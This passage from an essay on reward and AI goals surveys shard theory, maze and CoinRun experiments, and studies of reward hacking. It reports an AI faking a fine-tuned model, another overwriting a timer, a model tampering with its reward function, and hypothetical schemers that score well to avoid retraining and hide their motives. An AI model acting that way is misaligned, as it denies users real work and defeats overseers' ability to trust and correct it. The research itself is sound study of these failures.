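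Turner also uses people as evidence that reinforcement can produce decent values. Anyone who argues that it can't do so in an AI has to explain why it did in humans. One critic answered that reinforcement rewards successful deception, and that people stay fairly honest because others of similar intelligence catch them. The critic's concern is that a much more capable AI would not have that check. Turner replied that the result depends on which events get reinforced, and that designers control this far more in an AI than anyone does in another person. But designers can reinforce honesty only where they can recognize it, so his reply doesn't remove the critic's worry.

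### A network that looks for cheese

The most direct test of the theory on a trained network used one that moves a simulated mouse through a maze. Langosco and colleagues had trained the network to reach a piece of cheese, which was always somewhere in the top-right 5 × 5 squares. Reaching the cheese earned a reward of 10 and ended the episode. Training covered 100,000 mazes and 200 million time steps. The network has 3.5 million parameters and no memory. At each step it receives a picture of the maze and chooses to move in one of four directions or stay put.

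In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), supervised by Turner, studied what this network did when the cheese could be anywhere. They ran the network in 10,000 mazes and kept the 5,239 in which the cheese lay outside the old region and the mouse had to choose at some point between the path to the cheese and the path to the top-right corner. The mouse reached the cheese in 71.4% of these. In many of the others it headed for the corner, and in some it reached neither.

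The choice depended partly on context, in this case the layout. Using three measures of distance, the researchers correctly predicted whether the mouse would reach the cheese in 82.4% of cases, compared with 71.4% for always guessing "yes". Using the distances therefore removed a little under two fifths of the errors.

One of the three measures, the straight-line distance from the decision point to the cheese, made a difference to the mouse's choice even after the researchers accounted for the number of steps it would have to walk. An agent concerned only with getting its reward soon would ignore this distance, since it cannot walk through walls. Turner had proposed looking for the effect before the project began, based on shard theory, so this counts as a successful prediction. But the network's design could also explain the effect. Its layers combine information from neighbouring parts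 of the picture, so cheese that looks close may affect the decision more easily. If so, the result counts against the thesis that values depend little on design.

In an earlier forum post with the same title, Mini, Grietzer, Turner and colleagues (2023) reported that the mouse was more likely to choose the cheese when the decision point was further from the corner, the opposite of what they had expected. They had also wrongly expected to find one goal for the cheese and one for the corner, and at first dismissed the mazes that didn't fit as exceptions.

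### Editing the mouse's target

About halfway through, the network has 128 channels, each a 16 × 16 grid of numbers. The researchers found 11 channels in which the positive numbers followed the cheese around the maze. To test what these channels did, they replaced the numbers in them with those from a different maze. The mouse's most likely move at the decision point changed in 40% of 200 mazes when the cheese in the other maze was in a different place, and in 11% when it was in the same place. The channels therefore mostly carry the location of the cheese, but also some other information.

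The forum post gives a weaker result for the same channels. Averaged over 30 whole mazes, the swap changed the probabilities of the mouse's moves by 1.26% when the cheese locations differed and by 0.88% when they matched. Turner had expected a larger gap. But at many positions in a maze only one move makes sense, so the decision points are a better place to look for an effect.

The researchers then changed a single number out of 32,768, setting one position in one channel to 5.5. The mouse often went to the matching place in the maze and ignored the real cheese. The change worked best for places in the upper right and sometimes failed elsewhere.

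To measure how well such edits worked, Mini and colleagues averaged the probability of each correct step toward the new target. In 13 × 13 mazes, the average was 0.647 with an edit to one channel and 0.695 with edits to all 11. Over a path of ten steps, this difference would double the chance that the mouse walks straight to the target, from about 1.3% to 2.6%. Putting real cheese at the target worked better than either edit, so the network must have other ways of tracking the cheese.

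A second kind of edit made the mouse less likely to seek the cheese. The researchers recorded the network's activity at the start of a maze, once with cheese and once without, and subtracted the second recording from the first. When they subtracted this difference from the network's activity at every later step, the mouse usually ignored the cheese and headed for the corner. Adding the difference had no effect. The same difference also worked in other mazes, but generally only if the cheese was in about the same place. This suggests that the edit hid cheese at that spot from the network without changing any general interest in cheese.

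#### Motivation or belief?

In the forum post, the researchers described the channels as part of the mouse's motivation to seek cheese. A commenter asked why the channels weren't simply the mouse's belief about where the cheese was. Turner answered that any motivation must consist of mechanical parts that don't look like motivation, and that one way to redirect the mouse is to change where it believes the cheese is.

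The commenter's description fits the single-number edit better. A hungry person given a false memory of where the kitchen is would walk the wrong way but still want food. The edit shows that the network steers by an internal record of the cheese's location, but it doesn't show what makes the network go there. Still, we would expect such a record if the second thesis were true. The mouse also finds cheese in mazes it has never seen, so it hasn't merely learned a series of movements.

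It is harder to tell whether the network contains separate shards. A single calculation that weighed the distance to the cheese against the distance to the corner could produce much the same behaviour. The best evidence for separate parts comes from a third edit, which drew the mouse towards the corner. When the researchers combined it with the edit that hid the cheese, both effects appeared without interfering with each other. But reversing the corner edit didn't make the mouse avoid the corner, so the parts can't simply be turned up or down. The network also provides little evidence about bidding between plans, because nobody has identified a planner in it.

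### Shards and acquired value

Shard theory resembles Edelman's account of his robots in one respect. In both, a few built-in events trigger the learning signal, and the learner comes to respond to things that occurred alongside those events. This comparison is based on how the two mechanisms work, not on a source that links them.

In Darwin VII, the sight of stripes comes to excite both the motor area and the value area, but only the effect on the value area is acquired value. A shard influences decisions, so it corresponds to the effect on the motor area. The match is loose because the connection from stripes to gripping, like the baby's early reflex, involves no world model or plan.

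Acquired value changes what triggers the learning signal, whereas a juice shard doesn't by itself make the sight of juice rewarding. The shard affects learning indirectly, by changing behavior and therefore how often reward occurs. A baby that crawls to the kitchen will taste more sugar, for example, while a person who avoids the sweet shop will taste less.

An AI can have both. The maze network's training algorithm, Proximal Policy Optimization, learned an estimate of future reward alongside the policy and used it to compute the policy's updates. If a step towards the top-right corner raised this estimate from 6 to 7, the step would tend to become more likely, even before the mouse reached any cheese. The corner could acquire value during training much as stripes did in Darwin VII. The updates stopped after training, so the estimate could no longer change the policy, but the mouse still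 went to the corner.

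## Cases where the signal is the goal, and cases where it is evidence about the goal

No one has shown that the maze network works out how much reward its moves would earn. Turner's argument is much weaker for agents that do work this out before they act, and for at least one such agent it fails by definition.

### AIXI

AIXI is a mathematical model of an ideal agent. Hutter (2003), in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, splits each of its inputs into an ordinary observation and a reward, and defines the best agent as the one that maximizes expected total reward over its lifetime. AIXI doesn't know how its environment works, so it considers every computer program that could have produced its experience so far. In simplified form, it follows the plan p with the highest score:

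score(p) = Σ 2^(−ℓ(q)) × (r_k + … + r_m)

The sum runs over the programs q that fit the past, and ℓ(q) is the length of q in bits. The rewards r_k to r_m are those q would return for this plan, from the present step to the last. Each extra bit halves a program's weight, so AIXI favours simple explanations.

Suppose an AIXI has been putting away trash, and two programs fit its experience, one 10 bits long and the other 12. Both return a reward of 1 for putting away the next piece. For pressing a certain button, the shorter program returns 0 and the longer one returns 10. AIXI gives the shorter program four times the weight of the longer one, so pressing the button has an expected reward of 0.8 × 0 + 0.2 × 10 = 2, and AIXI presses it for the first time. A policy-gradient agent would not react to the button's reward until after receiving it.

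Turner agrees that AIXI optimizes reward, but AIXI doesn't learn this goal. Like any other input, each reward is evidence because it rules out programs that predicted something different. Reward is the goal because Hutter put it in the formula AIXI uses to choose actions. If he had instead put in the number of red objects AIXI will see, AIXI would still learn from every reward but would pursue red objects.

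Hutter warns that a sufficiently intelligent agent of this kind could manipulate or threaten the people who reward it, or hack into the reward channel directly. He expects AIXI to avoid hacking the channel because doing so would probably harm its long-term survival, and he compares this to people who avoid hard drugs.

That protection holds only while hacking earns less in total than honest work. If hacking yields 10 per step but destroys the agent after 20 steps, it earns 200, while honest work at 1 per step for 1,000 steps earns 1,000. If the agent could survive hacking for more than 100 steps, it would hack. Turner's imagined agent leaves its button alone because it cares about trash, a reason AIXI doesn't have.

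Designers could instead write a formula in which, for example, the agent judges imagined futures by its current reward function. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) calls this "current-RF optimization". Suppose the agent considers rewriting its reward function to return 10 for everything. AIXI would count those 10s as reward, but an agent using its current function would see no gain, because the trash would still be on the floor.

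Nobody can run AIXI exactly. In *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2012), Hutter describes it as more a theory or formal definition than an algorithm. *A Monte Carlo AIXI Approximation* (2009) presents a version that samples possible futures instead of examining all of them. This version has to learn to predict rewards from experience, and other practical planners also depend on learned predictions.

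### What a planner maximizes

AlphaZero, a DeepMind program, learned chess, Go and shogi by playing against itself. Its neural network takes a position and produces a probability for each move and an estimate of who will win. Before moving, the program searches possible continuations, using the network to choose which to explore and to evaluate them. MuZero, its successor, also learns a model of what each move leads to.

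A planner of this general kind scores a sequence of n actions roughly as

r̂₁ + γr̂₂ + … + γⁿ⁻¹r̂ₙ + γⁿV̂(sₙ)

The hats mark estimates. V̂ is a learned value function that estimates the total reward beyond the point where the search stops. In a board game the rewards are zero until the end, so for most of the game V̂ alone determines which move looks best.

Gwern Branwen, who writes about AI, argued that Turner's claim covers only a narrow class of algorithms and leaves out those that matter most. He asked in what sense a tree search does not optimize the reward. Turner agreed that a search does so if it uses the reward itself, but he did not accept this for AlphaZero, because its search relies on a learned evaluator, which might give high scores to something that was correlated with reward in the past, such as capturing pieces.

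Gwern answers that search corrects such errors. Suppose the network gives a score of 0.9 to capturing a queen, although the opponent can then force a win in five moves. A program that searches three moves ahead takes the queen, but one that searches six moves ahead finds the loss, which counts as −1, and chooses another move. Gwern also points out that Go programs of this kind give up territory when ahead if that makes the win safer, because a win by one point earns the same reward as a win by fifty.

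Gwern has the stronger argument for games. The program knows the rules, so more search brings its choices closer to those that score best on the real signal. Outside games, a planner can seldom search far enough ahead to reach a known result. One commenter gives the example of an AI deciding whether to try to invent a new kind of microscope from a half-formed idea. It is hard to imagine a reward function that could score such an idea, but a learned estimate could. The commenter adds that the estimate may never converge on the true reward in a changing world where many actions are irreversible.

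A variant of the devaluation test would show the difference. Suppose experimenters freeze a trained AlphaZero's network and then change the scoring so that giving checkmate counts as a loss. Early in a game, the search wouldn't reach the end, so the program would probably follow the network's old estimates and head for positions that used to be winning. Near the end, the search would reach checkmates and score them by the new signal, so the program would start to avoid giving checkmate.

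### Do capable agents have to plan?

Gwern argues more broadly that capable agents will plan, whatever algorithm trains them. Evolution, for example, produced people who plan even though it doesn't plan itself. A planning agent that learns that someone has moved its food can go straight to the new place, while one that relies on past reinforcement must first make several wasted trips. Training should therefore favour planning wherever circumstances change.

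His example is a choice between two arms of a slot machine. A simple network with no input, trained by REINFORCE while the left arm pays better, will keep choosing left after the payoffs swap. A network with memory, trained the same way but shown its past rewards, can switch after a few failures without any change to its parameters.

Suppose the better arm gives a reward 80% of the time and the other arm does so 20% of the time. Each failure on the arm that used to be better multiplies the odds that the arms have swapped by 0.8 / 0.2 = 4. If the odds start at 1 to 500, they are 256 to 500 after four failures in a row and 1,024 to 500 after five. A network that had learned to reason this way would switch after about five failures.

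The example shows that we can't infer that an agent ignores reward just because its training algorithm was model-free. It is weaker evidence that the network plans, because a one-line rule that counts recent rewards could replace the network, as Gwern notes. The designers also gave the network its rewards as an input, as Wei Dai's scenario required.

Another commenter doubts that planning always works best, because a planner needs an accurate model, can be misled where its estimates are wrong, and may do worse than rules of thumb that need less computation. Gwern replies that agents without a planner suffer from the same errors, often more severely. Developers mostly use policy-gradient methods when they train language models with reinforcement learning, so Turner's claim still covers an important part of current practice. But a model that reasons about outcomes before it answers may still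 be planning.

People plan, at least for important decisions, which makes them a difficult case for both sides. The philosopher Robert Nozick imagined a machine that could give its user any experiences they liked, and many people say they would refuse to enter it. A commenter who has done research in cognitive neuroscience argues that these people are still maximizing predicted reward, but doing it badly, because they imagine the families they would leave behind so vividly that the thought outweighs years of predicted pleasure. On this view, a more intelligent agent would predict its reward more accurately and enter the machine.

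The formula above suggests another explanation. A person who imagines the machine judges it by their current estimates, which formed around friends, work and food. Those estimates can rate a life without friends as bad, so a planner can reject an option even when it knows that option would bring the most reward. Intelligence would help the person predict what the machine does, but it would change the rating only if the rating came to follow the reward signal in cases like this one.

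### The reward theory of desire

Some philosophers think a learning signal determines what a creature wants because of what wanting is. Timothy Schroeder defends this view in *Three Faces of Desire* (2004) and builds on it with Nomy Arpaly in *In Praise of Desire* (2014). On their theory, to desire something for its own sake is to represent it as a reward. Something is a reward for a creature, in their sense, if representing it tends to contribute to a signal that drives a certain kind of learning.

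The argument starts from the observation that people who want something tend to act to get it, feel pleased when they have it, and learn from having got it. Most philosophers have identified desire with the tendency to act, but someone can want their team to have won yesterday's match even though nothing they do now could affect the result. Pleasure seems to be a response to getting what one wants rather than the wanting itself.

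Schroeder then appeals to neuroscience. Cells that release dopamine broadcast a learning signal in the brain, and the same system influences movement and pleasure. If one system is responsible for all three effects, he argues, then the word "desire" has always referred to that system, much as "water" referred to H₂O before anyone knew chemistry.

On Schroeder's theory, a parent whose thought of a safe child contributes to the signal wants the child to be safe. The theory doesn't imply that people want dopamine. Schroeder and Turner disagree about whether the signal determines what a creature wants, but neither thinks that a creature must want the signal.

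Darwin VII fits the theory poorly because its value area responds to both good and bad tastes. The signal marks both as important without making either a reward. A defender of the theory could point to the fixed connections that link good tastes to approach, but then those connections would have the role that the theory assigns to the learning signal.

Darwin X is a better candidate because its signal is positive over the platform and can be negative near a wall. If a sensor reading counts as a representation, Schroeder's theory would suggest that the robot wants to be over the platform. But its wiring makes it head for a place, whether or not the platform is there. Even if Schroeder is right about desire, we would still have to find out what the robot steers towards.

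Outcomes that a creature expects seem to be a counterexample. If a reward of 1 arrives when the creature expected 0.9, the prediction error is 0.1, and a fully expected reward produces no error, yet people still want things they are sure to get. Schroeder can reply that the outcome contributes to the signal even when expectation cancels it. In the first case, the error would have been −0.9 without the reward, so the reward raised the error by 1.

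A creature that has stopped learning is harder to explain if desire depends on reward learning. Suppose a surgeon disables someone's reward learning and leaves everything else intact. The person still plans a holiday, looks forward to it and enjoys it, so it seems absurd to say they no longer want to go. A defender of the theory could answer that desire is a natural kind, so something that behaves exactly like desire might not be desire, just as a liquid that looks like water might not be water. That answer is consistent, but it makes the theory less useful for predicting behaviour, because an AI would lose all its desires when its developers stopped training it and still behave as before.

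### Reward as evidence about what the designer wants

A robot could also treat its reward function as information about what its designer wants. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) describes an engineer who wants a robot to reach a target quickly and keep off the grass. She writes a reward function for dirt, grass and targets, but forgets about lava because there is none where she tests the robot. A robot that takes her function literally may later drive through lava.

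Their robot instead asks which true reward Alice might have had in mind. It assumes that she probably chose a proxy, the function she wrote down, that works well in her training environment:

P(proxy | true reward) ∝ exp(β × U)

U is the average true reward the robot would earn there by following the proxy, and β measures how good Alice is at designing rewards. The robot then uses Bayes' rule to compute the probability of each possible true reward given the proxy.

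Suppose Alice might consider lava either harmless, with a reward of 0 per square, or disastrous, with a reward of −10. Her training map has no lava, so U is the same in both cases, and the proxy gives the robot no reason to change its beliefs about lava. If it started out 90% sure that lava is harmless, it remains 90% sure. A robot that maximizes average reward would value each square of lava at −1 and cross it for a large enough shortcut. The researchers therefore made their robot plan for the worst plausible reward, so it treats each square as −10 and goes around the lava.

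In simulation, the training maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass, and the test maps were 5% lava. The robot that used inverse reward design entered lava less often than one that followed the proxy literally. This was true even when the robot had no lava sensor and received only 50 numbers that varied with the terrain. Both robots did worse when the proxy depended on a classifier that sorted every square into dirt, grass or target, because the classifier sometimes mistook lava for a target.

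A cautious robot that avoids everything unfamiliar will also avoid an unexpected pot of gold. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues suggest that the robot ask its designer follow-up questions. In *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018), the designer instead writes a separate reward for each training environment, and the robot combines them as independent evidence about one true reward. A mistake about grass in one reward might then conflict with the others. But extra rewards won't help with lava if none of the environments contain it.

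*Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) also starts from a set of possible true rewards and updates their probabilities. If the set leaves out what the designer wants, the robot cannot learn it from any amount of evidence.

These robots pursue what the designer wants only because researchers wrote that aim into the planning procedure. Uncertainty about the true reward isn't enough to make an agent do this. The agent in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) doesn't know the true reward either, but it optimizes a proxy, even when that proxy comes from people's choices.

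### When the best reward differs from the objective

Inverse reward design assumes that a designer who could write down the true reward perfectly would have no reason to use another. Satinder Singh, Richard Lewis, Andrew Barto and Jonathan Sorg showed that this can be false. According to Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' summary of that work, when the *agent* has limited abilities, the best reward to give it may differ from the designer's objective.

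In one experiment, a simulated animal lives in a small grid with two boxes and has to open a box to get food. The objective, called fitness, is the number of times it eats. In one version, the boxes stay empty for the first half of its life. The researchers tried many reward functions on learning agents and counted the meals. The best function rewarded both eating and opening boxes, although opening a box does not by itself increase fitness. Agents with this function practised on the empty boxes, so they were ready when the food appeared, and they ate more than agents rewarded only for eating.

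A robot that treated this reward as evidence of its designers' goals could easily misread them. If it assumed they wrote the reward for a near-perfect planner, it might conclude that they like open boxes. To infer that they wanted meals, it would need to know they designed the reward for a slow learner.

*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) demonstrates that rewarding a means can also ruin the result. Its opening example is a woman, also called Alice, who chooses vegetables over ice cream. She may enjoy vegetables, or she may dislike them and eat them for her health. Her choice looks the same in both cases, but a helpful assistant should cook more vegetables in the first and look for healthier ice cream in the second.

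The mathematical example has three states. The agent spends most of its time in a common state, where the reward is 0. From there it can reach an intermediate state, where the reward is −1 per step, and then a final state, where it receives a large reward M and returns to the common state. Suppose M is 20 and the agent spends an average of 100 steps in the common state each round. A round then takes an average of 102 steps and yields a total reward of 20 − 1 = 19, or about 0.19 per step.

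Suppose the designers mistakenly give the intermediate state a reward of 1 because it leads to something good. Under this proxy, a full round earns 21, or about 0.21 per step, while staying in the intermediate state earns 1 per step. An agent that maximizes the proxy will therefore stay there forever and receive a true reward of −1 per step, which is the worst possible result.

The error confuses reward with the value function, since the intermediate state has low reward but high value. Marklund and colleagues prove that in their example even slightly mixing the two is enough, provided M is large and the final state is hard enough to revisit. They also show how the mixture can arise. Designers often infer a reward function from people's choices between short pieces of behaviour. If people choose with the future in mind but the algorithm assumes they care only about what each piece contains,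 the algorithm can learn value in place of reward.

Something similar happened in *Montezuma's Revenge*, an Atari game in which the player must climb a ladder to reach a key. An agent trained with a reward function learned from human feedback stayed at the top of the ladder indefinitely. Marklund and colleagues attribute this to the same confusion. They acknowledge, however, that their theorem covers only the three-state example and that their definition of the confusion is probably too strict for real cases.

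The box experiment avoided this problem because the researchers chose among rewards by counting the agents' meals. A reward that made agents open boxes without ever eating would have scored badly. Designers can't make this check if they can't measure their real objective.

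## What experiments on trained AI systems show about their goals

Moving a correlate of reward can show whether an agent pursues it. Langosco, Koch and colleagues did this in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) with CoinRun, a video game in which a character starts at the left of each level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The only reward is 10, for reaching the coin. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, next to a wall.

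The researchers then put the coin in random places. The agent still dodged the enemies, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralization, in which an agent keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them to pursue something other than what earned the reward. The reward function contained no mistake. In every training level, a reward for reaching the end would have been the same as the reward for the coin, so nothing in training favoured the coin over the end of the level.

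### What the CoinRun agent was after

The agent might have been trying to reach the wall or just moving right. To find out which, the researchers built levels with an end wall that the agent could pass through. The agent reached the wall 114 times, and each time it went through and kept moving right.

As with the maze network, the training algorithm had learned an estimate of future reward, called a critic. The critic's estimate was much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and having a coin there made no noticeable difference. In levels with the permeable wall, the estimate peaked just before the agent went through it. An agent trying to raise this estimate would have stopped at the wall or turned back. In the terms used for Edelman's robots, the wall had acquired value, but the agent wasn't steering towards it.

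Langosco and colleagues propose a way to tell whether a behavior such as "go right" is a goal or only a habit. They compare how probable an agent's path would be if the agent were pursuing some goal with how probable the path would be under an arbitrary policy. They tested the method on two policies in a small grid. One always went to the place where the goal used to be, and the method gave it a 0.9999 probability of being goal-directed. The other had memorized a single route and moved at random elsewhere, and its probability was 0.07.

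This distinction is useful, but it depends only on the path. A robot that had learned a preferred heading for each place, as Darwin X may have done, could also score as goal-directed. The researchers say the calculation quickly becomes intractable in larger environments, so they didn't apply it to CoinRun.

Two of their other experiments show that an agent can learn a goal other than reaching a place. In one, the agent used keys to open chests and earned reward only for opening the chests. Chests outnumbered keys two to one in training, so collecting every key was a good strategy. When the researchers reversed the proportions, the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chests. Sometimes it spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the pictures of keys in its inventory display. In the other experiment, an agent that had learned to find a yellow line had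 to choose between a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials.

Misgeneralization in CoinRun was easy to reduce. Putting the coin in a random place in 2% of the training levels made the agent much better at pursuing it. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, replicated the original failure and found that scattering the coins over the rightmost 20% of each level was enough to make the agent seek coins anywhere. A later study, *CoinRun* (2023), reports success with an agent whose rewarded training always had the coin on the right. The agent then continued learning in levels where the coin had moved, without reward information, and learned to go for the coin.

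These fixes depend on someone knowing which correlates to separate. In the game used for the maze-solving network, Langosco and colleagues found that the agent kept using location until the cheese had varied over quite a large region. This surprised them because location had already become an imperfect guide to reward.

### Specification gaming and reward optimization

Large language models might pursue reward itself, a possibility that hardly applied to the CoinRun agent. Their training data includes text about reward, and they often cheat on tasks that a program scores. Commentators have taken the cheating as evidence against Turner's 2022 argument that agents do not usually come to pursue reward.

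In December 2025 Turner replied that people were confusing two behaviours. In specification gaming, an AI finds an unintended solution that scores well, such as writing the expected answers to a test directly into its code. In reward optimization, the AI tries to increase the reward signal for its own sake, for example by making its reward function always return the largest possible number. Turner's argument was about reward optimization, and he thinks nearly everything observed so far is specification gaming.

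*Confusion around the term reward hacking* gives an example of the difference. Researchers at METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, asked OpenAI's o1-preview model to speed up a script that fine-tunes another model, without changing what the script did. After several failed attempts, o1-preview made the script copy an existing model and add a little random noise, so that the result looked fine-tuned. The model seriously failed to do what the researchers asked, but it interfered with the task's output and not with the scoring.

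It isn't always clear whether an AI is optimizing for reward. A commenter on Turner's post mentioned an AI that, when told to minimize the running time of a function, overwrote the timer so that it returned zero. The commenter thought this looked more like reward optimization. Another replied that a timer is an input to the reward function, like a camera, and that tampering with an input is different from tampering with the reward. That seems right as a description of the mechanism, but the distinction is weak evidence about motives, because an AI that wanted reward and could reach only the timer would also overwrite it.

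If a model mentions reward in its written reasoning, that also doesn't settle whether it wants reward for its own sake. Turner gives four readings of a sentence such as "To get higher reward, I should do X". The model may be using "reward" loosely to mean doing well. It may be imitating text in which AIs talk this way. It may want reward because reward helps it get something else, or it may want reward for its own sake. In 2022, Turner argued against only the last of these.

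### Tampering with the reward function

Turner's main evidence is *Sycophancy to Subterfuge*, a 2024 Anthropic experiment in which researchers tried to lead a Claude model gradually towards modifying its own reward function. By Turner's count, the model did so in 8 of 33,000 trials, although the reward function was plainly broken. He had predicted that trained systems would not be motivated to tamper with their reward, and he considers the prediction successful.

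The count is good evidence that this model had no strong, general drive to raise its reward by any available means. It is weaker evidence about what the model was pursuing the rest of the time. Turner points out that an AI can optimize reward without touching the reward function, by choosing whatever action it expects to earn the most, and that the experiment did not test for this. A model whose goal was reward might also leave the function alone because it expected someone to notice the change, or because it never considered making one.

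Further training could also make a rare action common, as in Wei Dai's scenario. Developers can prevent this by keeping the reward function out of the model's reach, but then we learn little about the model from the absence of tampering.

Several commenters on Turner's post accepted his distinction but doubted that it mattered much. One argued that o3, an OpenAI model trained heavily with reinforcement learning, wants in some sense to "solve the task", but that its idea of the task is closer to what earns reward than to what people intend. On this account, o3 would tamper with testing code but would not short-circuit its own reward. The commenter still expected more training of this kind to be dangerous, for reasons similar to those that make a pure reward optimizer dangerous.

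Another commenter asked what developers would do differently if they learned which kind of AI they had, since a deployed model usually has no reward signal to overwrite. Someone replied that if a model truly pursued reward, protecting the reward function would matter much more, and developers would have little reason to worry that the model had learned some unrelated goal. They added that models may keep learning after deployment, in which case there would still be a reward signal.

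A third objection was that many people would stimulate their own reward systems if they could do so reliably. The commenter thought, much as Hutter does, that people mostly avoid drugs because drugs are a poor way to obtain reward in the long run. Turner explains their caution differently, and counting tampering attempts can't show which of the two explanations is right.

### Several motives for one training record

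In *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, Mallen and Shlegeris (2025) try to explain why training does so little to determine an AI's motives. In their model, as in shard theory, many influences, which they call cognitive patterns, together shape an AI's decisions. To predict which patterns will grow, one works out what each would make the AI do and whether that behavior would lead training to strengthen the pattern.

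They call a pattern a motivation if it favours actions expected to lead to some result. This describes behaviour, and they don't claim that the network contains a separate part for each motivation.

Suppose a coding AI earns one point for every test its program passes and up to five more from a second model that judges the quality of the answer. There are ten tests, and two of them are wrong. An AI that wants to write the program its developers intended passes eight tests and gets 13 points. Three others could get all 15:

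- An AI that wants reward satisfies the two wrong tests because they pay.
- An AI with some unrelated long-term goal, such as making paperclips, does the same because a high score keeps training from changing it and gives it influence after deployment. Mallen and Shlegeris call this kind of AI a schemer.
- An AI with several narrower motivations, such as passing tests and pleasing judges, satisfies the wrong tests because it likes passing tests.

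Training scores cannot distinguish these three types, because all three would score perfectly. Someone who initially thought the third type 60% likely, the first 30% and the second 10% should keep those estimates after seeing a thousand perfect scores. The estimates depend instead on whatever made one type more likely before the scores came in, which Mallen and Shlegeris call the implicit prior.

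Their considerations favour different motivations. A single general motivation may take fewer parameters to represent than a collection of narrow rules, which favours reward-seekers and schemers, but narrow rules are faster to apply. The number of possible goals favours schemers, because many long-term goals could each produce one, while there are few ways to be a reward-seeker. The developers' intended motivation earns only 13 points, but it may start with an advantage if the model has read a lot about it.

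That last possibility is more realistic than it looks from the sums, because training rarely reaches the best possible score. Mallen and Shlegeris believe that many current models never learned some cheats that would have raised their reward, because they never tried them during training. So high reward helps predict a motive but doesn't override every other consideration. This is compatible with Turner's view that training builds on whatever the agent was already doing.

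The model suggests a test that would distinguish some of the motives. Developers could credibly offer an AI high reward for doing something harmful. A pure reward-seeker would accept, even if it knew that the developers would then try to train the tendency away. An AI that cared about its influence after deployment would refuse in order to hide its motive. But an AI with the intended motivation would also refuse, so the test would identify only one of the dangerous types, the reward-seeker.

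A follow-up post, *clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, acknowledges that the model leaves out an important process, an AI's reflection on its own motivations. An AI that deliberates about what it wants might end up with motivations that we would not predict from its training record.

### Rewarding cheats, and getting cheats without reward

In November 2025, MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic reported the effects of rewarding cheating in production training, in *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL*. One cheat changed an object's equality test so that the object counted as equal to the right answer whatever it contained. The effects extended beyond code. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, by Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), summarises the earlier paper as showing that training on open cheating increased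 misaligned behaviour on prompts unlike those used in training.

Inoculation prompting can partly prevent this. Developers change the instructions during training to permit the cheat, so that cheating no longer goes against what the model was told to do. The bad behaviour then spreads less, even though the cheat earns the same reward. Reward alone therefore does not determine what a model learns to pursue.

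Cheating can also increase when the reward is never wrong. *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels* (2025) reported that training with perfect labels could make a model more likely to write answers to incorrect tests into its code. *Confusion around the term reward hacking* uses this result to argue that a model may cheat without having learned to do so from a faulty reward. For instance, training that correctly rewards persistence might produce a model that fakes a solution to an impossible task instead of giving up.

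This fits the idea that reward strengthens whatever computations led to it, including some that the grader would not have approved of. Commenters dispute how much credit that idea deserves. One thought its supporters had earned credit mostly for devising an interesting experiment, since many other people would have given the result a reasonable probability if they had been told the set-up. Another pointed out that earlier work had already produced bad behaviour from perfectly labelled training data.

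If goals are hard to choose through reward, developers might instead try to instil them beforehand. In *It's Just a Small Weapon*, Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) tested whether such goals last through later training. They taught gpt-oss-20b, a small open model from OpenAI, a short constitution that included the rule never to game an evaluation. They trained it first on invented documents about the rules, then on answers that followed them, and finally with rewards from another model, which judged whether gpt-oss-20b had followed the rules. After that, they trained it on coding tasks in which cheating earned reward.

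The experiment measured cheating on tasks whose tests contradict the instructions, so a program that follows the instructions must fail the tests. In models that had not learned the constitution, this training raised the cheating rate on one set of tasks from 3% to 38%. Models that had learned the constitution also learned to cheat. Continuing to reward them for following it during the training did not reduce the cheating.

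The researchers also gave the models short writing tasks and told them about an exploitable scoring method, such as a program that would mark a thank-you note by counting words like "grateful". On these tasks, however, the models with the constitution still cheated less than the others. They appear to have learned to cheat where it had been rewarded and kept more of the old rule elsewhere, as one would expect from shard theory. The experiment doesn't show whether the cheating models were pursuing reward or only trying to make the tests pass.

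### Changing what a model believes about its grader

The CoinRun experiment separated two correlated factors by moving a coin. Højmark and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI did something similar by changing language models' beliefs. They wanted to know how much a model's behaviour depends on its beliefs about what earns reward from its grader, the process that scores its output. They call this dependence "reward-seeking".

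For one test, they generated thousands of documents, including memos, news articles and academic papers, about a world in which OpenAI's grader prefers one way of building a list in the programming language Python and users prefer another. They trained one copy of the model on these documents and another copy on documents with the preferences swapped. Then they gave both copies ordinary programming tasks and compared

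gap = R(grader prefers A, users prefer B) − R(grader prefers B, users prefer A)

where R is the rate at which the model writes its code in style A. A model with a fixed habit would have a gap of zero. If style A appears 80% of the time in the first copy and 30% in the second, the gap is 50 percentage points in favour of the grader.

The documents describe what graders and users like and never how AIs behave, because a model could imitate the behaviour it had read about. They also have to give graders and users opposing preferences. In early trials that described only one party's preferences, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that European law favoured a certain style, concluded that the leadership must approve of the law, and adopted the style. Højmark and colleagues kept the preferences out of the prompt because models often recognize a prompt that contains them as a test.

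To check the method, the researchers trained three models: one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. The measured gaps mostly favoured the party each model was trained to please. The exception was the model trained to please users, which leaned slightly towards the grader on three of four sets of tasks. The researchers attribute this to weak training and to the original model's existing lean towards the grader.

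#### The o3 checkpoints

They then applied the method to four versions of o3 saved at different points in a long run of reinforcement learning, before any safety training. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, the model's tendency to side with the grader rose during training, whichever party the grader was set against. The gaps between the other parties changed comparatively little. The rise was clear on two of the four main sets of tasks and uncertain on the other two.

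Coding style is harmless, so the researchers repeated the test using honesty instead. In this task, the model has to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, then finds that it can't complete the task without that tool. One set of documents said that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and the other set said the reverse.

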